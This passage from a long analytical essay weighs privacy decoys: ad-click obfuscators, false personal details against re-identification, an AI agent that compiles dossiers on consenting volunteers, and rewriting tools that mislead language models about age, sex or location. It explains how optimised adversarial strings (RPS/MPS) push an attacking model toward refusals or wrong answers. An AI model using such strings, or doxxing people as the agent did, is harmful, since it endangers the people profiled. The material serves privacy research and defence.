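The imitation of AdNauseam and the Track THIS pages did worst at combining distortion with concealment. The researchers suggest that AdNauseam is easy to spot because its decoys are always ad links. For the same amount of distortion, Harpo was harder to detect than any alternative, though random product pages came close. The researchers did not test TrackMeNot. Every tool became easier to detect as the number of decoys grew.

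The classifier used only the topics of the pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a website could also check whether the page is open in a background tab, or test for the extension itself. They think changing how the browser responds could defeat these checks. The experiment tested only whether the classifier could detect that a history contains decoys, which is easier than determining which visits are decoys. A tracker that flags the nurse can discard her profile, which she may welcome, or study it more closely.

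Degeling and Nierhoff (2018) had already misled a commercial profiler in *Tracking and tricking a profiler*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pair used feedback from BlueKai, a data broker owned by Oracle, to choose which pages to visit, and BlueKai then assigned incorrect interests. The pair did not try to hide the decoys from BlueKai or limit how many they needed. Like Seznam, BlueKai seems to have treated the decoys largely as genuine activity.

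### Protest, delay and cost

*Obfuscation* (2015), by Finn Brunton and Nissenbaum, defends decoys even when they don't hide people perfectly. It argues that people with little power over how others collect their data can use decoys to protest, buy time and make collection more expensive. In *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019), Bruce Schneier, who had criticized TrackMeNot, shared an essay that recommended both of Nissenbaum's tools on the grounds that opting out of surveillance is futile.

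AdNauseam has done best as a protest. "We built AdNauseam because we are tired of hiding," Howe said in Adland's *AdNauseam* (2016), and Google noticed, since it banned the extension and its spokeswoman later mentioned it by name. But Google defended its filters, and there is no sign that it changed how it tracks people. Howe and Nissenbaum recognise that protest conflicts with concealment. A company that cannot detect the tool receives no message, while one that detects it can discard the user's data. They offer the slider as a compromise, with more visible protest at one end and less risk of detection at the other. The sceptics' first premise is therefore no objection for a protester, who wants to be noticed, but it is a serious one for someone like the nurse, who would install the tool to hide.

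The book's classic example of buying time is radar chaff, strips of foil that Second World War bombers dropped to create false echoes on enemy screens. An operator could eventually tell the foil from the aircraft, but the crews needed only a few minutes. Ad auctions are similarly quick, and Harpo's decoys misled bidders at the time of the auction. Profiles last much longer. Zhang and colleagues note that data brokers often keep page visits for 12 to 18 months, which leaves time to improve a filter and apply it to the stored record. The nurse will also still be playing the cello next year, so a filter that detects this interest late can still make the profile more accurate.

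The argument that decoy clicks raise costs is the weakest, because the cost falls mostly on advertisers rather than ad networks. When Google accepts a decoy click, the advertiser pays. Dave and colleagues put the website's usual share at about 70%, and the ad network keeps the rest, so an accepted decoy earns the network money in the short run. When Google rejects the click, the advertiser pays nothing, and Google was already running filters against much larger frauds. Howe and Nissenbaum hope that advertisers will mistrust the networks and demand change. Zer-Aviv told Adland that a few days of browsing on one computer could cost advertisers hundreds of dollars. The 2021 test, with several browsers, earned its website $100, so at a 70% share advertisers paid about $143.

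Howe and Nissenbaum also argue that discarding decoy users' data costs companies money, and that tracking would become unprofitable if companies had to ignore enough people. That may be true, but blockers already test the idea on a far larger scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people use them, and companies still find it worthwhile to track everyone else and look for ways around the blocking. The 50,000 copies of AdNauseam that its makers distributed before the ban are unlikely to have cost the industry more.

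## False personal details and identity matching

Decoy searches and clicks depend on volume, but someone who posts under an invented name has perhaps a few dozen facts about herself in her posts, and she can falsify any of them by hand. Her adversary is an outsider who can read the posts but not the platform's internal logs, and who compares the posts with public information about named people. The false details work if this comparison does not rank her real name first.

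### The case for lying

flyingpenguin's *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, a 2026 blog post by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, makes the case for lying in reply to the re-identification study by Lermen and colleagues. Ottenheimer accepts that language models have made it cheaper to unmask people, but argues that "active profile poisoning makes defense cheap too". Users no longer have to keep their identities perfectly separate. They only have to plant enough small contradictions, such as a few false hints about where they live and some inconsistent details about their work, that the model comparing candidates cannot settle on one. Ottenheimer expects the attack's 45% recall at 99% precision to collapse as a result.

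The argument for posting false details assumes, correctly, that the attack treats what people write about themselves as true. It also assumes that a few contradictions outweigh the true details left in the posts, and that an adversary whose confidence scores are based on honest profiles cannot recognise a match that lies have spoiled. The last assumption is that lying takes the user less effort than dealing with the lies takes the adversary.

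Ottenheimer says the study should have tested what happens when even 5% of the candidate pool is deceptive. This would probably have little effect on the attack as a whole. If 5% of the 987 people the attack targeted had lied well enough to avoid being found, its recall would have fallen from 45% to about 43%. A false detail mainly protects the person who plants it, so the case for lying depends on how much a few lies help that person.

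### Matching that tolerates wrong details

Ottenheimer describes the new attack as a point that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov made in 2008, with better automation. The comparison weakens the case for lying about personal details, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their attack to work even when some of the information is wrong. Lermen and colleagues adapted that attack as their older method.

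Netflix had published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov supposed that an adversary knew a few of one subscriber's ratings, perhaps from public film reviews, and wanted to find that person's full record. Their program works in three steps:

1. It goes through every record and gives it points for each film the adversary knows about. A record earns more points the closer its rating and date are to the ones the adversary has.
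2. It multiplies the points for each film by 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated it), so rare films count for more. A film that 100 people rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 people rated.
3. It accepts the record with the highest total only if that total beats the runner-up's by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the totals. Otherwise it reports no match.

A wrong rating adds little or nothing to the true record's total, but it doesn't disqualify the record, and the correct ratings still add points. In the researchers' tests, eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. The program can tolerate two wrong ratings out of eight because it seldom needs all eight.

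The wrong ratings in that test represented mistakes in an adversary's information, not a subscriber's attempt to deceive. Someone who lies on purpose can choose false details that all point to the same stranger. Whether this prevents a match depends on how much evidence the true details provide.

### What two lies cost the adversary

Suppose again that the nurse lives in a city of 8 million people, so that singling her out takes 23 bits. The adversary is comparing her forum account with a named woman, and four details agree:

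- Both play the cello, which is true of 1 person in 1,024 (10 bits).
- Both work on a children's ward, true of 1 in 4,096 (12 bits).
- Both use the same bus route, true of 1 in 256 (8 bits).
- Both belong to a film club, true of 1 in 128 (7 bits).

If the details are independent, they add up to 37 bits, which is 14 more than the adversary needs.

The nurse's forum account disagrees with her public record on two other details, because she lied about her birth year and the town where she grew up. A stranger's account would almost always disagree on such details, but a person's own account can too, because people lie, make mistakes and leave old information online. If the adversary expects one detail in eight to be wrong for these reasons, a disagreement is about eight times as likely between strangers as between a person and her own account. Each disagreement therefore subtracts log₂ 8 = 3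 bits from the evidence that the account is hers.

The two lies therefore cost 6 bits and leave 31. That is still 8 more than the adversary needs, so the odds that the named woman wrote the posts are 2⁸ to 1, or about 250 to 1. (An adversary who expects errors should also give slightly less weight to each agreement, which would lower the odds to about 150 to 1.)

The result depends heavily on how many errors the adversary expects. The table repeats the calculation for the same four agreements and two lies.

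| Share of details the adversary expects to be wrong | Cost of each lie | Bits left | Odds that the named woman wrote the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 bits | 31 | 250 to 1 |
| 1 in 32 | 5 bits | 27 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 in 128 | 7 bits | 23 | even |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 17 | 1 to 64 |
| None | unlimited | none | ruled out |

So Ottenheimer's claim would hold for an adversary who trusts almost everything people write, but not for one who expects an ordinary amount of error. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, and Lermen and colleagues did not measure how heavily their model penalised a contradiction, though their film example suggests that small contradictions have little effect.

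However, an adversary who tolerates errors is less able to rule out the wrong people, because ignoring contradictions in the nurse's case means ignoring them in a stranger's too. If lying became common, adversaries would have to rely more on matching details and would make more mistakes about people who had revealed little.

#### More lies, or fewer true details

If each lie removes 3 bits of identifying evidence, the nurse would need five lies to bring the odds of a match below even. Deleting every mention of the children's ward would remove 12 bits, as much as four lies, without leaving a contradiction that someone could notice.

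Lies have more effect on an adversary who insists on near certainty. Accepting only matches that are at least 99% likely to be right requires about 6.6 bits more than the minimum. The nurse's account passes that test with two lies in it, but a third lowers the odds to 32 to 1, or 97%, and the adversary discards the match. Ottenheimer's target, recall at 99% precision, is a good one in this respect because a few lies would reduce that figure first. But an ex-husband looking for one woman has no reason to discard a name that is 97% likely to be right.

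Lies also help people who have revealed little. If the nurse had never mentioned the bus, the other three details would total 29 bits, and the odds would be 64 to 1 without lies and 1 to 1 with two lies.

A larger pool of candidates also makes a person harder to identify. Ottenheimer objects that Lermen and colleagues extended their results from 89,000 candidates to 100 million by drawing a line through four points, even though a denser pool contains more near matches. In this example, going from 8 million candidates to 100 million raises the information needed to identify the nurse by 3.6 bits, which protects her slightly more than one extra lie would.

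Ottenheimer also suspects that one of the models had already seen the Hacker News profiles in its training data. If so, the attack would have relied partly on memorized identities rather than inference, which would be a fair criticism of the study's results. It would also make decoys planted now less useful, because the model would have learned the profile before the false details were added.

#### Contradictory lies and consistent ones

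Ottenheimer recommends contradictory details, which mislead less than consistent ones. Suppose the nurse grew up in Hull. If she names Hull in half her posts and Whitby in the other half, an adversary who thinks the two equally likely loses only one bit and can check both towns. If she names Whitby in every post, the adversary loses all the bits Hull would have provided, plus 3 more because Whitby doesn't match her record. A contradiction also shows that one of the statements is false, whereas a consistent lie looks like any other fact until the adversary compares it with an outside record.

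Telling the same false story for four years takes the kind of discipline that Ottenheimer says people no longer need. Ottenheimer also says that people who depend on a pseudonym already treat their online persona as something they construct. That is probably good practice, but such a persona works largely because it leaves out true details, whereas the nurse's posts still mention the ward and the cello.

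The adversary would name the wrong woman only if the lies fit her better than the true details fit the nurse. Suppose a stranger matches both lies, and each match adds 10 bits of evidence that she is the target. Her score is 20 bits, minus 3 for each of the four true details that don't fit her, which leaves 8. The nurse's score is 31. The nurse could close that gap only by copying much of a real woman's life, and her ex-husband might then go to that woman's home.

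### When a lie removes the right person

These sums assume that the adversary compares the account with the right woman, but a lie can prevent that. Suppose the nurse in Leeds writes that she lives in Bristol, and the adversary searches a professional network for children's nurses in Bristol. She does not appear in the results, so the adversary never checks whether the cello and the film club match. The adversary has used the city as a hard filter, a condition that every candidate must meet, as in the last row of the table.

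Some ways of identifying people rely entirely on hard filters. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together were enough to single out 87% of the US population. If someone links two databases by requiring an exact match on those three fields, one false birth date will make the program find nobody or the wrong person. At the other extreme, Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which showed that four points in place and time single out 95% of people in mobile phone records. A phone leaves far more than four such points, so someone who falsified a few would still leave plenty to match.

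The four-step attack falls between these extremes. Its later steps consider only the 100 accounts on the shortlist, so the attack fails if a lie keeps the right account off it. But the right account only has to rank among the closest 100 out of 89,000, or 1 in 890. That takes roughly 10 bits of information, while singling out one account takes more than 16. A couple of lies among many true details probably wouldn't keep the account off the shortlist, but falsifying both the city and the job might if the profile says little else.

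An adversary can also work around a false detail. If the search for a cello-playing children's nurse in Bristol finds nobody, one of the details may be false. With six details, the adversary can repeat the search leaving out each one in turn, which takes six searches, and then each pair, which takes 15 more. A person might not finish all 21 searches, but a program easily can.

The lie about Bristol is therefore most useful against someone who searches only once. A company trying to match a million accounts may settle for the easy matches, but anyone looking for the nurse in particular will search again.

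### An agent that starts from a name

False details can also help a person whose name the adversary already knows, by misleading the adversary about other facts. Kanary writes of clients for whom hiding where they live is "a matter of life and death". Their adversary is looking for an address, not trying to match an account. A study of AI agents published on December 1, 2026 by Paleka and colleagues tested this kind of investigation and included a small trial of decoys.

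The agent writes a dossier on a person using only sources that anyone can query online, with no access to closed government or company systems. It starts from a name and enough other information to distinguish the person from namesakes, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian news report on the study. It then searches social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data.

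The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. The average dossier had about 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and 27% rated the potential harm from the information as high.

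Some of the findings came from places where few people would think to plant a decoy. The agent found unlisted sections of people's websites by guessing many possible addresses. It also inferred time zones from Git, a program developers use to track changes to code, which records the local time of each change. A programmer who claims to live in Lisbon but has years of changes recorded in Toronto's time zone is inconsistent in the same way as a browser extension that reports Windows as the operating system but lists Linux fonts.

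The agent also worked out the home address of one volunteer who was certain they had never published it. A false address might have made the agent less sure, but it would not have removed the evidence pointing to the true one.

#### Comparison with professional investigators

To compare the agent with people, the researchers hired three professional private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other private details. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services.

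| | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right. However, there were only seven volunteers, and the investigators were at a disadvantage because they could not interview anyone, visit places or use some online sources. The comparison is better evidence of the price of a desk search than of whether software can replace a detective.

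For people considering decoys, the price of checking a lead matters most. A false detail used to waste the time of somebody charging $72 an hour, who might drop the case. An agent can check a lead for a few dollars, so there is less reason to stop. Even with the larger budget, though, the agent failed on about 19 of the 88 questions. A false detail probably has its best chance on questions like those, where little true evidence contradicts it.

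### One volunteer's decoys

The researchers tried decoys with one volunteer, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The false details were small and easy to reverse: an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, the wrong birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The aim was to mislead the agent or use up its budget.

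Neither worked well. The finished dossier included a note that the person was engaging in "deliberate light obfuscation", as the article renders it. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking.

The difference between the decoys makes sense because other records can contradict a birth year, a home town or an internship date, and according to the article, the agent's cross-checking explains the result. No record shows that an invented woman does not exist, so the agent had to search for her. A false item that nothing contradicts therefore costs the adversary more than an altered fact, but only slightly, since 5% of the average price of a dossier is about $5.

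These figures contradict Ottenheimer's claim that "Poisoning inverts the economics" of these attacks. If each additional invented detail raised the agent's cost by another 5% of the original $100, the volunteer would need 20 of them to double it to $200. According to the article, 30 hours of a professional investigator's time costs about $2,200, so the agent would still cost less than a tenth as much.

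The language-model agent's note about obfuscation is direct evidence that decoys can draw attention. Here, that attention could not help identify the volunteer, because the agent already had their name, but the note added an unflattering statement to the dossier. An employer or border official who reads that a person deliberately obscures their past may look more closely at them.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to the nurse. The trial involved a single volunteer, so it cannot show how often an agent would notice decoys. The decoys were also mild, and a false birth year that someone has used everywhere for a decade would be harder to contradict. Most importantly, the agent began with a known name, which gave it true records to compare each false item against. Someone trying to identify a pseudonymous account has no such records until they find the right person, and until then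 a false home town can still mislead the search. The trial is therefore good evidence against planting a few lies around one's real name, but much weaker evidence about lies told under a pseudonym.

### Mistakes the agent made without any decoys

The agent also made mistakes when nobody was trying to mislead it, which suggests that a better lie might fool it. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. The figure is that high because the dossiers were so long. Antipov reports that when the researchers examined 20 of them closely, about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be settled. At an error rate of 3%, a dossier with only 115 independent statements would have a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake.

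In one dossier, the agent took a Facebook page that a family had made for its cat to be the profile of the volunteer's sister, though the family was not trying to fool anybody. The cat had its own page, while the girlfriend, as far as the article describes her, was only a name in a paper's acknowledgements. An invented relative with a social media profile might well get into a dossier as a fact, and Paleka and colleagues' single trial does not rule this out.

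Even so, an invented sister would do little to hide a volunteer's address or an affair, because a false statement misleads the adversary only about its own subject. That may be enough for a person who wants to hide one specific thing, such as which of two towns she has moved to, if the false answer has better support than the true one. The agent's errors are less reassuring for a person who wants to hide who she is, since 95% of the statements in the 20 dossiers were true.

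The errors could also hurt the person they concern. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed had the potential to cause serious harm. In one case the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Someone who shifts the dates of an internship to confuse a profiler makes that accusation more likely and gives it evidence. The false accusation also casts doubt on the agent's verdict about obfuscation. Many people have an old home town on one profile and a date entered carelessly on another, and a reader of their dossiers could not tell them apart from someone who had planted decoys.

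## False hints in text: misleading a model about age, income or place

The small lies that one volunteer planted for an AI agent failed mainly because other records contradicted them. An adversary who only wants to guess a pseudonymous writer's age or income, not their name, often has no such records, so a false hint works if it makes the guess wrong. Experiments on this kind of guessing, called attribute inference, have produced the best results so far for false information. The adversary in them could be another forum user, a platform's staff or the company that runs a chatbot.

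### How a model guesses a trait

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that language models can work out personal traits that a text never states. Their attack is a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert investigator in a guessing game, reason step by step about the content and language of someone's comments, and give its three best guesses about one trait. Researchers usually test eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income level and relationship status.

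A model can infer a personal trait from a single remark. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), a model read an invented comment whose writer still makes shakshuka, a dish of eggs and tomatoes, the way their mother taught, and correctly inferred that the writer was born in Jerusalem. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 525 invented posts with known answers, GPT-4o guessed 71% of traits correctly and a small Llama 2 model guessed 54%. Today's models would probably do better than either.

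### Removing a hint or planting a false one

The simplest defence is to mask names, places and dates, but this prevents few correct guesses. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which Microsoft's masking service lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 55%.

Staab and colleagues later developed a method that removes hints. One model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning, another rewrites the passages that gave the trait away, and they repeat this for several rounds. The rewriting model may make a detail vaguer but may not invent one. It may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I".

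Frikha and colleagues' method, IncogniText, makes the change that this rule forbids. Suppose the nurse writes that the ginnel behind her ward floods whenever it rains. "Ginnel" is a northern English word for an alley, so it hints at Leeds. A program that removes hints would change the word to "alley", while one that plants false hints might use "the alley by the harbourside", which could lead a model to guess Bristol.

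False hints should help most with traits that have few possible values. If a program deletes every clue to the nurse's sex, a model that guesses at random will still be right about half the time, while a false clue can push its accuracy below that. Frikha and colleagues' test results fit this reasoning. Removing hints prevented less than half of the correct guesses about sex and relationship status and only 8% of those about income level. IncogniText prevented 86% of the correct guesses about income level and at least 90% for every other trait.

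### How IncogniText works

The program protects one trait in one piece of text as follows:

1. The user picks a false value for the trait, or the program draws one at random from a list. A 30-year-old might become 45.
2. A model reads the text, guesses the trait and explains which clues it used.
3. If the guess is wrong, the program stops, so a post that already misleads the model stays as it is.
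4. If the guess is right, a model rewrites the post as if someone with the false value had written it, leaving the rest alone. It works from the explanation and the false value and, in the best-performing version, the true value too.
5. The new text goes back to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

More than 80% of the posts needed only one rewrite. The researchers then asked an attacking model to guess the traits from the 525 invented posts and from 196 real Reddit posts in which people had disclosed something about themselves.

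| Defence | Correct guesses, invented posts | Correct guesses, real posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| Hints removed | 43.2% | 40.8% |
| False hints inserted | 7.2% | 12.8% |

Adding false hints distorts a text more than removing real ones. A model scored the rewrites for meaning, readability and made-up content. On the invented posts, IncogniText scored 92.2 out of 100, compared with 98.8 for removing hints. On the real posts, the scores were 87.5 and 98.0. Frikha and colleagues point out that the scoring model penalised the false hints as inventions, though the user wants them there. That is a fair defence for forum posts, but if the nurse asks a chatbot about a medicine and the program has changed her age, she may get the wrong advice.

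The user also needs a rewriting model that won't collect the original text. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device, to imitate IncogniText's rewrites. The attacker guessed 18.1% of traits correctly from this model's rewrites, down from 40.8% before the training.

### How much the false hint contributes

The fall from 71.2% to 7.2% overstates how well the method works, because the same model, Microsoft's Phi-3-small, both rewrote the posts and tested the result. The program kept rewriting until Phi-3-small guessed wrong or the rounds ran out, and the researchers then measured success by having Phi-3-small guess again. When three other models did the rewriting and Phi-3-small only attacked, it guessed correctly 13.5% to 15.4% of the time, which is a better estimate of what a user could expect from an unfamiliar attacker.

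The 43.2% for removing hints may also make that method look worse than it is, since its developers reported 26% with GPT-4. The fairest comparison comes from another test, in which Frikha and colleagues changed only whether the rewriting model received a false value to aim for.

| Rewriting model | Correct guesses, no false value | Correct guesses, false value |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 36.0% | 9.5% |
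| Llama 3 70B | 36.4% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 17.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 38.1% | 14.5% |

The false value lowered the attacker's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points with every model. This is good evidence that a false hint protects a trait better than no hint, at least when the model treats the text as true.

A stronger attacker might recover more. The researchers chose Phi-3-small because it guessed best in their own trials, but they did not test a larger model on the rewritten posts. In Yan and colleagues' tests on posts with the hints removed, GPT-4o guessed 39% of traits, while a small Llama 2 model guessed 29%.

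The scoring also counts any wrong answer as a success for the defence, even a near miss. If the model places the nurse in Bradford, ten miles from Leeds, she may not feel well protected. The correct answer may also be the model's second or third choice. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests on posts with the hints removed, the attacker's first guess was right 27% of the time, but the correct answer was among its top three guesses 56% of the time. The top-three figure exaggerates the danger for traits such as sex, where two guesses cover nearly everyone, but an attacker looking for a city can easily check three.

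### Adding a string that misleads the model

Yan and colleagues try to disrupt the guessing directly with a two-part system called TRACE-RPS. One part, TRACE, removes hints from the text. It finds the words that contribute most to a guess by using an open model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each word. A rewriting model then edits those words and the passages that the attacker's reasoning relies on. In one example, it changed a Bond fan's phrase "a bloke in Montreal" to "a person in a city", and the attacker's guess changed from male to female.

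RPS adds a short string of text to the post and leaves the rest unchanged. A program starts with a fragment written by hand, replaces parts of it with random pieces of words, and keeps any change that makes the attacking model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". It repeats this up to 10,000 times. With both parts in place, every open model tested guessed fewer than 5% of traits correctly. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess at random, which brings the success rate back up to between 13% and 16%.

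For models that answer anyway, the researchers built MPS, a variant whose string makes a particular wrong answer more likely, such as "male" for a woman. Against Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, the string alone cut correct guesses from 57.5% to 10.3%. Combined with TRACE, it cut them to 4–5%, depending on which model did the rewriting.

Building these strings requires more access to the attacking model than IncogniText does. The program needs the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, so the researchers could build strings only for open models. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro they could use only TRACE, which left 27% and 24% of guesses correct. A user also rarely knows which model an adversary will run. Refusal strings also worked on some other open models, including two Llama models that were not used to build them, but that is weak evidence that they would work on commercial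 models from other companies.

Nor does the string mislead people. Anyone who reads the nurse's post will still see "ginnel" and think of Leeds.

### How well people do without a tool

Wang and colleagues asked 240 American adults to rewrite short comments so that a model could no longer infer a particular trait from them. Each participant saw four comments and was told which trait a model could infer from each. Only 28% of the participants' rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it was given the same information and a simple instruction.

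Participants often missed the clues that revealed a trait. One comment said that the writer's passengers had shown more respect since the writer turned 30, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed "driving them around" to "when I gave them rides", which left the clue in place. Before learning the answer, participants also judged which traits a model could infer. They recognised the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers, and did worst on occupation. A false hint about a job does little good if the writer hasn't noticed the true one next to it.

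The researchers also sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Making the meaning ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The last row covers only 12 rewrites, seven of them successful. The researchers also picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for this analysis, so 58% is close to the average for the sample and does not show how often such rewrites work in general. Even the study's example of a successful misdirection is barely false. The model had guessed that the writer of "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" was single, and in the rewrite the writer had just finished sorting the laundry. The study therefore gives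 no reason to think that people who invent details by hand do better than people who delete them.

### If the adversary knows about the rewriting

The low accuracy of attackers' guesses on IncogniText's output becomes a weakness if the adversary knows that a post has been through the program. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes the method as randomising the attacker's guesses, but in the experiments the target value was never the true one, so the guesses were reliably wrong. The attacker guessed sex correctly at most 10% of the time. If only two values are recorded for sex, an adversary who picks the opposite of the model's guess will be right at least 90% of the time, compared with an average of 71% on unprotected posts.

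The adversary can do this only by knowing which posts to reverse the guesses for. If 1 writer in 1,000 uses such a program, reversing every guess would give the wrong answer for nearly everybody else. As with decoy searches, the program's rarity protects the nurse, unless something about her posts reveals that she uses it.

Yan and colleagues tested attackers who expected a defence, but only against the string that makes a model refuse. One attacker cut up to 64 characters from the end of each post, and another had GPT-4o remove anything that looked odd before guessing.

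| | Correct guesses, Llama 2 7B | Correct guesses, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Refusal string | 1.7% | 0% |
| Refusal string, attacker cuts the end | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Refusal string, GPT-4o cleans the post | 23.6% | 33.9% |

Cleaning the post restored 44% of the first model's original accuracy and 59% of the second's. It would probably work against the misleading string too, since that is also odd text attached to an ordinary post. It would work much less well against "the alley by the harbourside", which looks like part of the story.

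An adversary can also try to reconstruct the original wording. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) describes an attacker who knows the rewriting method and applies Bayes' rule. For each altered word *y*, this attacker picks the original *x* that maximises

Pr(*y* given *x*) × Pr(*x*)

which balances how often the method turns *x* into *y* against how common *x* is to begin with. Experiments in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) suggest that such reconstruction is easier when a rewrite preserves more of the original meaning. Those experiments concerned hidden passages, not false traits, but the finding is awkward for IncogniText, which tries to change as little as possible. Everything else in the nurse's post would still describe a children's ward in Leeds.

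### Whether altered text looks altered

Frikha and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep the text natural, but they did not test whether a person or a program could pick out the rewritten posts. The nearest evidence, from other ways of disguising text, is mixed.

Older methods of disguising a writer left traces in the text. *IDT* (2024) describes a program that hides a writer's traits by making small edits. People judged its output clearly less fluent than that of another method, which translated whole texts into another language and back. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) reports that KiP, a language model trained to disguise writing style, sometimes produced broken words and stray formatting. A reader who saw errors like these in a forum post would have good reason to suspect that a tool had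 been used.

Newer general-purpose models write more smoothly. The doctoral dissertation *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) tested simple instructions such as "write differently" on models small enough to run at home. The rewritten text was inconspicuous and kept its meaning, and programs that identify authors by their style did little better than chance on it. Many people also use language models to polish ordinary posts, so smooth machine prose alone would probably not suggest that the nurse had something to hide. But these tests concern how a text sounds, and a false hint that reads well can still contradict what the same person wrote last month.

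### Many posts from one account

IncogniText assumes that the adversary sees only one text. It suggests that users could protect several texts by joining them first, but people add posts to a forum account over years, and they can't include posts they haven't written yet.

Frikha and colleagues recognise that several rewritten texts could together reveal the true value, because it never appears in them. Suppose there are four income bands and the program picks one of the three false ones at random for each of the nurse's posts. After ten posts, there is a 95% chance that all three false bands have appeared, and the only one missing is hers. She can avoid this by choosing one false band and keeping it. An adversary who knows about the program can then rule out only that band, though her older posts may still reveal the true one. The researchers also propose picking at random from all the values,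 including the true one, but leave this for future work.

Adversaries who combine posts can also learn things that no single post reveals. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 50 invented social media users with 500 illustrated posts. Of the private details that could be inferred, 63% required clues from more than one post. An AI agent built to connect these clues scored 0.55 on a scale that gives more credit for specific and sensitive findings, while the best alternative scored 0.44. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), agents inferred 28 attributes per person for Reddit users with fewer than 300 comments and 99 for those with more than 800.

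A false hint in one post therefore has to outweigh the true hints in all the others, but there may be only a few of these. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a profiler that correctly guesses 86.7% of traits on a set of invented accounts and identifies the posts behind each guess. Deleting those posts reduced its accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. With a tool like this, the nurse could find and change the few posts that give away her city instead of rewriting four years of posts.

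Only one of these studies measured how a rewriting defence weakens as posts accumulate, and it concerned writing style. Ma and colleagues tested whether a program could match rewritten posts from each of 250 Reddit users to another batch by the same person. They counted a match as correct if the right account was among the program's top eight guesses. Random guessing would succeed 3.2% of the time.

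| Posts in each batch | Not rewritten | Rewritten by KiP | Rewritten by Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 11.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 60.7% |

KiP disguises each post separately, and the traces it leaves add up across posts. Ma and colleagues' method generates four versions of each post and chooses among them based on the whole account, favouring those that make the two batches less alike and each batch more like other people's. It protects users much better than KiP, but most of the benefit is still lost with 16 posts. The researchers warn that it could also lead an adversary to mistake one user for another.

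A writer who fools a model about all eight standard traits may still be identifiable by name. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 interviews about people's use of AI whose speakers an earlier attack had identified. They rewrote the interviews in several ways and had web-searching agents try to identify the speakers again. They did not test false hints. When the interviews were rewritten with Staab and colleagues' method, which removes hints, the agents still identified 10 to 12 of the 53 speakers, depending on the attacking model. Li, Wen and Li's own method did about as well when it looked only for clues to the eight traits. When it also looked for other distinctive details in each interview, the agents identified between none and seven. For the nurse, those details would include the cello and the youth orchestra.

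## Adversaries that adapt after the data is published

The tests of false hints show what a model could guess on the day of the experiment. Forum posts last much longer than that, and anyone who copied them can run a better model on them years later. This is the sceptics' fourth premise, and it depends on three claims:

1. Anyone who can read a post, photo or log can store it.
2. The author cannot change the decoys in a stored copy.
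3. Methods for removing or ignoring decoys keep improving.

If all three hold, a decoy works only if it withstands every method that appears while the information still matters.

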